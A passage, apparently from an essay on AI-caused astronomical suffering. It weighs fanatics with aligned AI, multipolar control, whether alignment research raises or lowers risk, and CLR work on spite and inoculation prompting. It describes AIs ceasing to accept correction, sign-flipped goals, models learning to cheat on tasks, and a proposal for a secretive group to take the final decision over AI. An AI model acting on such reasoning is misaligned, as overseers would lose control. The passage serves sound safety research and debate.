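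A more promising reply is that many fanatics hold false beliefs. If an AI could show them that their enemies weren't demons, or that no god had ordered them to punish those enemies, they might stop wanting to. Some alignment proposals would build in this kind of correction by having the AI do what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer, rather than what they want now.

According to the same essay, this wouldn't necessarily work on a fanatic, whose deepest wish may be to have been right. Its example is the leader of a theocratic state who has had thousands of people tortured and killed, and who gets a superintelligent AI in 2040. Learning the truth would mean accepting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about him might spare him this and make the world match his scripture instead, even if that meant building the heaven and hell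 it describes. He might also reject the idea that more knowledge should change anyone's faith, and his idea of a better self might be a more zealous one.

Religious belief can also be a reason not to build a hell. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have recommended building one, and most believers would call it blasphemy, since in Christianity and Islam only God may judge the dead. Many Christians also believe that everyone will eventually reach heaven, or that the damned will cease to exist. A sincere believer with an obedient AI might therefore be less dangerous than someone who wants revenge and uses religion as an excuse. An AI that corrected false beliefs would help with some fanatics, but someone would have to design it to do so, and a fanatic with strong tools could choose one that simply obeyed.

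One commenter placed hope in corrigibility, because an owner who gave cruel orders could withdraw them years later if the AI still accepted correction. Ruthenis replied that the AI might not keep accepting it. The owner would gradually give the AI more freedom to use its own judgement, until it had a fixed idea of what the owner wanted and no longer asked. The owner might also never find a reason to reconsider. Someone who had condemned a hated group to eternal torment probably wouldn't visit them, and to someone who did, the victims might look so broken and inhuman that the punishment seemed fitting.

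The commenter found these worries reasonable but thought the dangers too unlikely to make extinction preferable. This scenario lasts only if the AI stops accepting correction (or its owner never corrects it) and the owner keeps wanting people to suffer despite having everything else. The commenter has met few people like that. A correctable AI seems to make an eternal hell less likely, though it doesn't help those who suffer before the owner relents.

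### Rule by a few

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares a world that continues as usual with one in which AI gives everyone a very long life and one in which AI kills everyone. One reader said that this leaves out a fourth possibility, less extreme than astronomical suffering, in which powerful people align AI with themselves and rule everyone else forever. Another suggested that Bostrom had deliberately set such outcomes aside to keep the comparison simple.

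A third reader doubted that the powerful would want servants once machines were better at everything. On this view, the outcome depends on whether rulers are sadistic or just selfish. A selfish ruler might let everyone live in luxury and brainwash them into being grateful, which is unpleasant to contemplate but arguably better than today's world of illness and death. The critic answered that rulers also want to feel superior. Kings made their subjects call them "Your Majesty", though it brought the kings no material benefit. An all-powerful ruler might make people fight wars for show or redesign their minds to enjoy serving.

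In an earlier discussion, someone suggested to the critic that at least some of the powerful would be kind and would set up places where the powerless could live happily. The critic asked why most people would end up there rather than under someone crueller, and got no answer. If the powerful divided the population at random, the share of people living under cruel rulers would equal the share of rulers who were cruel.

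Contented slaves don't live in a hell as defined here, however humiliating their position, because they aren't suffering. The war games could be a hell. A ruler who only wants to dominate may also be satisfied with a court of a few thousand people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly argues that most egoists would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas someone with a moral mission may want every star. A vain tyrant is therefore less likely to cause suffering on a cosmic scale than a fanatic who believes that evil must be punished wherever it exists.

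### If several groups have the tools

Total control by one group is only one way strong tools could lead to a hell. Stephen Clare, who has written about stable totalitarianism for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave an illustrative estimate of the chance that a single totalitarian regime rules the world forever. He assumed a 10% chance that some AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets it first, and a 1% chance that the state can then entrench itself permanently. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 30,000.

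But according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they permanently controlled only 1% of the reachable universe. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers would share control after transformative AI arrives. If defence is easier than attack, the other powers might be unable to stop a cruel one. North Korea, for example, has an economy of only about $30 billion but has survived, partly because it could do enormous damage to an attacker.

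Suppose ten groups each control a tenth of the universe, and each has an independent 2% chance of wanting a hell. The chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.98^10, or about 18%. The expected share of the universe that becomes a hell is 2%, the same as under a single ruler with a 2% chance of wanting one. Dividing power therefore makes it more likely that some part of the universe becomes a hell, but much less likely that all of it does. Neighbours might also pay a cruel regime to stop, though fanatics tend to regard compromise as betrayal. Hostile neighbours could also make threats or go to war.

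In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that this kind of spread is hard to prevent. He thinks safety researchers worry too much about whether humans or machines will be in control and too little about how much destructive power the machines provide. Aligned AI won't stay aligned with the public's wishes if armies and criminals can copy the technology and remove its restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen expects other groups to build superintelligent AI with conflicting aims unless one organisation dominates everyone.

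He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should train them, but someone who trains nothing else will eventually swim worse. Likewise, controlling AI is only one part of making it safe. Critics took him to mean that nobody should align AI, and he added a postscript saying this wasn't his view.

Nielsen is mainly worried about mass death, so his argument doesn't directly show that hells are likely. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill more than four million people. Its leaders wanted most of humanity to die and a small chosen group to survive. A group like this with stronger weapons might end the world, which would prevent a later hell. But his case against relying on alignment also applies to cruelty, because an AI that refuses to torture anyone offers little protection if others can train a version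 that will.

### The argument for secrecy

Ruthenis concludes that three ideas are dangerous together, and that people who understand them should be careful about whom they tell. The ideas are that an AI can have almost any goal, that intelligence confers enormous power, and that human preferences are complicated. Anyone who understands all three may ask whose preferences the AI will serve, and then whether it could serve their own. Ruthenis doesn't want governments, armies, the general public or most of the rich to start thinking this way.

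Vaguer warnings are acceptable. People can say that more capable AI will lead to bad outcomes, which might be enough to slow development, and they can explain the full picture to the heads of AI companies and leading researchers. Ruthenis cites the anger over AI-generated art as opposition that could produce useful regulation without giving anyone the idea of becoming a god. The same reasoning makes international cooperation suspect. If rival powers agreed to finish alignment research before launching their AIs, and then succeeded, they could impose their own values on the future, which Ruthenis considers a hyperexistential catastrophe.

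Ruthenis proposes that the final decision should instead go to a small group of altruistic people who know philosophy well, probably from the online community that discusses AI risk. Ruthenis admits that this sounds like a supervillain's plan, but argues that the struggle to gain and keep power corrupts people, rather than power itself. Members of this group would have earned their position through curiosity and ideals, and would use their power only once, by writing a few lines of code while others watched.

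A commenter replied that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they wouldn't abuse power, because this belief helps them gain it. If so, the members' good intentions before gaining power would be poor evidence of what they would do with it. Ruthenis answered that this explains little about how power changes people, but conceded that the group might disagree about the goal and that its most vicious member might win. Ruthenis also accepted that power-seekers could take over the community, and mentioned a billionaire associated with it who had recently turned out not to be very nice.

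The defence is also weak because the group would have to deceive people and exclude rivals for years to keep its work from every government and rich outsider, while the prize grew more valuable. That looks a lot like the struggle for power that Ruthenis blames for corruption. Outsiders couldn't check the group's motives, because the plan depends on secrecy. Readers of the essay on fanaticism warned that concern for the distant future could produce fanatics, since almost any means can seem justified when the stakes are nearly infinite. A secretive group that is certain of its own goodness and trusts nobody else would have two of the three characteristics in the essay's definition.

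Another commenter argued that the group should try to prevent any single moment of total control, whoever would hold it. Ruthenis asked how anyone could stop the power-hungry from capturing a slower and more open process, and suspected that this might be harder than alignment. The commenter had no solution. Both options leave a problem unsolved, but the open process at least lets outsiders notice when something is going wrong.

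Secrecy also has to work. A commenter doubted that governments and armies would fail to notice what AI could do, and expected them to take over the leading projects as it became more powerful. If they will understand it anyway, it would be better for them to have thought about whose values to install before they seize the technology. The choice can be put in a simple form. Let *n* be the probability that powerful people work it out without help, *g* the benefit of secrecy if they don't, and *l* the harm it does if they do but are unprepared. Secrecy is worthwhile only if

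(1 - *n*)*g* > *nl*

If *n* is 90%, *g* has to be more than nine times *l*. Ruthenis could accept this and argue that *l* is tiny because governments would choose badly however long they had to think, but that requires a very low opinion of even democratic governments.

The idea is no longer much of a secret. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses what would happen if someone like Stalin had an aligned AI. It recommends measures such as better security at AI companies, controls on computing power for AI, protection against coups, and training AI systems not to be fanatical. Nielsen suggests that people who want to help ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions elsewhere in society. Governments would have to carry out many of these measures with voters' support, so both would need to understand the danger that Ruthenis hoped to keep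 from them.

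## Whether progress in alignment raises or lowers the overall risk

Better alignment tools make some futures of astronomical suffering less likely and others more likely. They reduce the chance that an indifferent AI fills space with suffering workers, but they also make it easier for cruel people to get what they want, and a single error could reverse the values of an AI that holds human ones. Whether further alignment research raises or lowers the total risk depends on which of these changes is larger.

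### The near-miss curve

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve of tax revenue. A tax rate of 0% raises nothing, and neither does a rate of 100%, because nobody bothers to earn money they can't keep, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik argues that without any alignment research, AI would pursue something like paperclips, and it couldn't narrowly miss human values because nobody had aimed it at them. With perfect alignment research, it wouldn't miss at all. Near-miss risk is therefore about zero at both extremes and highest somewhere in between. Research raises the risk up to that peak and lowers it beyond it.

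The argument about bits implies a similar curve, but Ruthenis puts the peak in a very narrow range of tool strength just below *K*. The next table shows how much the width of that range matters, assuming that *K* is 10,000 bits and that *B* is equally likely to take any value from zero up to a limit that research raises. The narrow range covers the last 100 bits below *K*, with a 1% chance of a hell if *B* falls inside it. The wide range covers the last 4,000 bits, with a 10% chance.

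| Upper limit of *B* | Near-miss risk, narrow range | Near-miss risk, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 0.0025% | 1% |

Both columns rise and fall in the same way, but the values in the wide column are 400 times as high. In the wide case, research that raises the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 bits does a lot of harm, and later research undoes only part of it.

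The range would be wide if AIs with partly right values tended to keep people alive, or if training on human text brought AIs close to human values before anyone could aim them precisely. In the second case, humanity might already be partway up the curve. The peak would matter less if the tools improved suddenly. Haste would make it matter more. One participant in an online discussion of alignment work that backfires thought near misses were more likely if little time remained, because people would then try desperate methods. Another asked how doing 95% of the necessary research could lead to astronomical suffering, and wanted a more realistic example than SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds. That request is fair, because a few imagined cases are poor evidence for a high peak.

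The risk curve falls to zero at its right-hand end only because perfect alignment research, by definition, includes perfect checking. Stronger alignment tools don't by themselves make sign errors rarer, so improving them leads to a plateau in risk. The risk falls only when somebody finds better ways to catch errors.

Near misses also don't require a single AI to take over the world. In one of Tomasik's examples, an animal advocate named Anthony persuades Briana to care about animals. Briana decides that wild animals suffer so much that she campaigns to reduce wilderness. This horrifies Anthony, and by his standards it would have been better if she had taken up an unrelated hobby such as stamp collecting. Tomasik thinks similar failures could happen even if AI develops gradually. He worries less about changes in human values than about errors in AI, because people have similar brains and instincts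 that should prevent the most extreme changes.

### Adding the other causes

The curve leaves out every other cause of a hell, but the earlier examples give rough figures for some of them. Suppose an AI with near-random goals produces a hell as a by-product 2% of the time, and that among projects with strong tools, 2% choose a hell and 1% reverse a sign by mistake. Suppose also that the dangerous range is the narrow one. In the first column of the next table, *B* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20,000. In the second, research has doubled the upper limit to 40,000. In the third, there is also an independent team that cuts the rate of sign errors to 1 in 10,000.

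| Cause of the hell | Weaker tools | Stronger tools | Stronger tools and a second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of a near-random goal | 0.99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Tools just short of *K* | 0.005% | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |
| Reversed sign | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.0075% |
| Deliberate choice | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 2.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |

A peak this narrow hardly affects the overall risk. Research raises that risk here because strong tools lead to a hell 3% of the time and weak ones only 2%. If only 0.5% of those in control would choose a hell, the figure for strong tools would be 1.5%, and the same research would lower the overall risk.

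The result also depends on which outcomes one counts. Someone who cares only about the expected amount of suffering would focus on reversed signs and deliberate hells, and research without better checking raises the probability of both by half. But on Ruthenis's assumptions, the same research also cuts the chance that the tools are too weak to prevent extinction from 50% to 25%. It adds about 24 percentage points to the probability of a good future and 0.25 points to the probability of a hell. To oppose the research on these figures, someone would have to consider a hell roughly a hundred times as bad as a utopia is good, as many people with suffering-focused views do.

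### When concern for suffering backfires

On Tomasik's figures, putting concern for suffering into an AI's goal does more harm than good if the chance of a sign flip is above one in a million. A slightly longer formula brings out the assumptions behind that threshold. Let *d* be the default amount of suffering as a share of the maximum, *a* the fraction of it that a concerned AI would remove, and *p* the chance of a sign flip. Let *q* be the share of the maximum that an AI *without* this concern would create if its goal flipped. The concern removes *ad* when the AI works and adds 1 - *q* when the goal flips, so it is harmful in expectation when

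*p*(1 - *q*) > (1 - *p*)*ad*

For small *p*, the threshold is about *ad*/(1 - *q*). Setting *d* to 10^-6, *a* to 1 and *q* to 0 gives Tomasik's result.

For a paperclip maximiser, *q* is close to zero, because a reversed one would only get rid of paperclips. It is probably much higher for an AI that has most human values. Even if its goal doesn't refer to suffering, it includes people being healthy, free and loved, and the reverse is a world of sick, captive and lonely people. The threshold rises to 1 in 100,000 if *q* is 0.9, and to 1 in 10,000 if *q* is 0.99. If the guess of 1 in 30,000 from the online discussion of sign errors is right, the concern would be harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second.

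Negative and classical utilitarianism share the same worst possible world, so *q* is 1 for a choice between them, and giving suffering extra priority adds nothing to the damage from a flip. The calculation is therefore a much stronger reason to hesitate before giving an AI anything like human values than to leave suffering out of those values if the AI will be given them anyway.

Concern for additional kinds of minds is an exception. Tomasik argues that persuading people to care about insects makes a reversed AI more likely to create astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches. Concern for digital minds could be even worse, because computers may be able to hold far more minds than could ever exist biologically. By the standards of someone who cares about these minds, a reversed AI that ignored them would create only a small part of the suffering it could have, so *q* would again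 be low.

The default amount of suffering matters just as much. A 1% chance that somebody deliberately builds the worst possible hell would raise expected suffering to at least a hundredth of the maximum, which is 10,000 times Tomasik's figure. If a concerned AI could prevent that hell, the threshold would be at least 1 in 100. But if a cruel group finished first, the concern that kind people had built into their own AI might not stop it, in which case *a* would be small.

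### The dispute over the net effect

DiGiovanni gives reasons to expect alignment to reduce s-risks. An uncontrolled AI might run huge numbers of suffering computations and be especially willing to start conflicts, while an aligned one would give people time to decide how to settle space without accidentally causing suffering. But he also notes that people may not care about digital minds, that an AI with human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life, and that alignment helps malevolent people and makes near misses more likely. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive, meaning beneficial under a wide range of assumptions, which is a weaker claim than that it is harmful.

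Alignment work can also increase s-risks by keeping humanity alive. The person who started an online discussion among effective altruists pointed out that some AI takeovers would end in extinction without astronomical suffering. Preventing these leaves humanity able to cause suffering in other ways. One reply was that survivors could spend a long time on moral reflection and might find new ways to reduce suffering. DiGiovanni has doubts about this kind of argument, because people may settle space before they finish reflecting, and the distances between their civilisations would then make agreement hard. Ruthenis objects to treating survival as a goal in itself, since people could survive in conditions worse than death.

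Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment research. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gives the example of a robot that cleans houses. Nobody would buy one that couldn't tell rubbish from belongings, so companies have to solve that small alignment problem before they can sell it. But success also brings in money for building more capable AI. If methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, the research will have made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

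An AI safety researcher in the same discussion defended alignment work by comparing it to darts. The bullseye scores very highly and stands for the future people want. Some other parts of the board have hugely negative scores, because an AI that wants something vaguely like what its designers intended could cause astronomical suffering. Missing the board scores zero and stands for an outcome such as a paperclip maximiser. Better aim could be dangerous if everybody would otherwise miss the board. But the researcher thought that even obvious methods would hit it, since every developer wants an AI to do what they ask, and that better aim would then help.

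Experiments show that language models have learned human concepts, including cruelty, which supports the premise that AI trained on human text will hit the board. The conclusion that better aim lowers the risk doesn't follow as easily. The questioner replied that random and intended goals lie on a continuum, so if a little alignment can make things worse far from the bullseye, a little more might make things worse closer in. That would happen if the negative areas surround the bullseye, because a player with improving aim would hit them more often before hitting them less. The researcher also assumed that hardly any human wants astronomical suffering, which the survey on creating hells makes less certain.

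The two then disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. The questioner felt unable to tell whether most AI safety work does good or harm. The researcher imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game. One reads the rules and the other watches television, and the researcher would bet on the team that reads the rules. The example shows that thinking ahead is better than improvising, but a board game has a known goal, and leaking the winning strategy harms no one. They agreed that some research is safe to publish, such as an analysis of what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit. The researcher thought most technical work was like this, while the questioner thought much of it involved trade-offs.

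Participants in a second discussion had a similar dispute about narrow alignment, which makes an AI follow instructions on particular tasks. One participant, who was close to 50/50 on whether most alignment work increases s-risks, worried that narrow methods would lead to attempts at full value alignment before safeguards against hells existed. This worry applies mainly if AI would otherwise be severely misaligned, because in that part of the near-miss curve, better alignment still raises the risk.

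Gloor thinks the question of whether alignment research raises or lowers s-risks gets too much attention. He argues that AI companies will try to align their systems whatever altruists do, so altruists aren't deciding whether alignment research happens at all. He also argues that when it is this unclear whether work raises or lowers s-risks, its effect is likely to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at reducing them. This is right about the expected effect, since equal chances of raising and lowering a risk by one percentage point average out to zero. But the actual effect could still be large, so finding out its direction could be very valuable.

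He recommends a portfolio in which some people work on alignment and others on s-risks, to make a good future more likely and a hell less likely. In the example in the table of causes, stronger tools raise the total risk from 2.5% to 2.75%, and adding the second team lowers it to 2.0%. The reduction comes from the second team's checking, since the risk would also fall to 2.0% with the weaker tools. The portfolio therefore gives stronger tools to people who care mainly about extinction, while still leaving people who care mainly about suffering with a lower risk of a hell than before.

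### Choosing designs that fail safely

Gloor admits that targeted work on s-risks requires predictions about a world that AI has already transformed, and that people who look for the worst outcomes may talk themselves into expecting them. He answers that agents keep pursuing their goals across very different circumstances, so anyone who can shape the goals of the next powerful AIs doesn't need to predict those circumstances in detail.

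Hyperexistential separation can help people choose among alignment methods. A participant in the second discussion suggested that people worried about s-risks should study the available methods and favour those whose failures would be furthest from astronomical suffering. If alignment is fairly easy, several methods may work, and this criterion gives a reason to prefer one of them. If alignment is so hard that nobody can be picky about methods, an existential catastrophe is likely anyway, and the priority is to discourage last-minute gambles that could end in something worse.

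One way to apply the principle is to build limited task systems, which never hold a complete account of human values. The researcher who proposed the darts comparison thought at first that hardly anyone was still trying to build full human values into an AI, but later found exceptions and called the claim an overstatement. Ruthenis expects limited task systems to lead to a dystopia and would rather do nothing than spread the methods for building them before anyone can create a utopia.

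Some designs fall between the two, such as an AI that learns only its overseer's short-term wishes, like staying comfortable and in control. A participant in the second discussion warned that the overseers might then live in protected bubbles, where hostile AIs could threaten them. Another replied that living humans could decide how to respond to threats and improve their policies over time, with AI's help. An AI that ignored all threats, and could override its owners to do so, might reduce the danger of extortion but would itself be an existential risk.

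Gloor also suggests training early systems to think only about the near future, or preventing them from modelling distant superintelligences. Threats work only on an agent that can understand them, so a distant rival would have no reason to threaten an AI that never considered what that rival might do.

### Preventing spite and cruelty

Another approach tries to make AI less malicious even if alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists four ways that training could produce spite, a general preference for harming others:

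- Spite can make threats credible, because an agent that enjoys revenge will carry them out.
- Harming others may earn a high score in competitive training, and the AI may come to value the harm itself.
- The AI may infer spite from human preferences, correctly or not.
- It may learn something harmless in training and generalise it badly.

Developers could try to prevent spite in an AI by changing its training data or how they score it. For instance, they could remove human feedback that rewards excessive revenge, or avoid judging agents only by whether they beat each other. These changes may take little effort, and a misaligned AI without spite would have one less reason to torment anyone. It could still create workers that suffer, out of indifference to them. Removing spite might also remove other malicious traits. In a sample of 1,261 people, spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy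 (0.74) and sadism (0.59), though nobody knows whether these traits go together in AI.

According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk has shifted its focus from measuring properties that make s-risks more likely, especially in conflicts between AIs, to studying how spite, sadism and a desire to punish arise in language models and how to prevent them. The Center would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent to people than malicious. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) claim in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. This is plausible, because an AI that hates people could either kill them or torment them. If they are right, this work avoids much of the dispute over whether alignment research raises or lowers the overall risk.

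The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested a technique called inoculation prompting. When training a model on examples of bad behaviour, researchers add an instruction that asks for that behaviour, then remove the instruction after training. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to develop a malicious character. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the technique can prevent emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that it also works when the misalignment comes from learning to cheat on tasks.

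Two later studies listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest that the technique needs care. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, conditionalization means that a model ties what it has learned to the prompt it saw in training. Removing the prompt can then hide a trait that the model has still learned. *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes a selective version of the technique, meant to preserve desired traits and leave fewer prompts that bring the bad behaviour back.

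In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, so that later training could select a better character for the assistant. But this doesn't remove the villainous characters, and someone could still deliberately train the model to play one.

The Center has also run experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It had not published the results when it reviewed its work in 2025. If this training does make models spiteful, developers would know to avoid it, but a malicious developer could use the finding to make a spiteful model.

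The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main programme aims to persuade AI companies to make their systems capable of safe Pareto improvements, including surrogate goals. The Center warns that decisions early in AI development could rule these out. In 2025, it began drafting policies to propose to the companies, and its more recent work includes tests for behaviour and reasoning that would interfere with such improvements. It also studies how its own interventions could backfire, since promoting safe Pareto improvements might sometimes undermine them. It planned to spend part of 2026 working out under what conditions companies could safely adopt its proposals.
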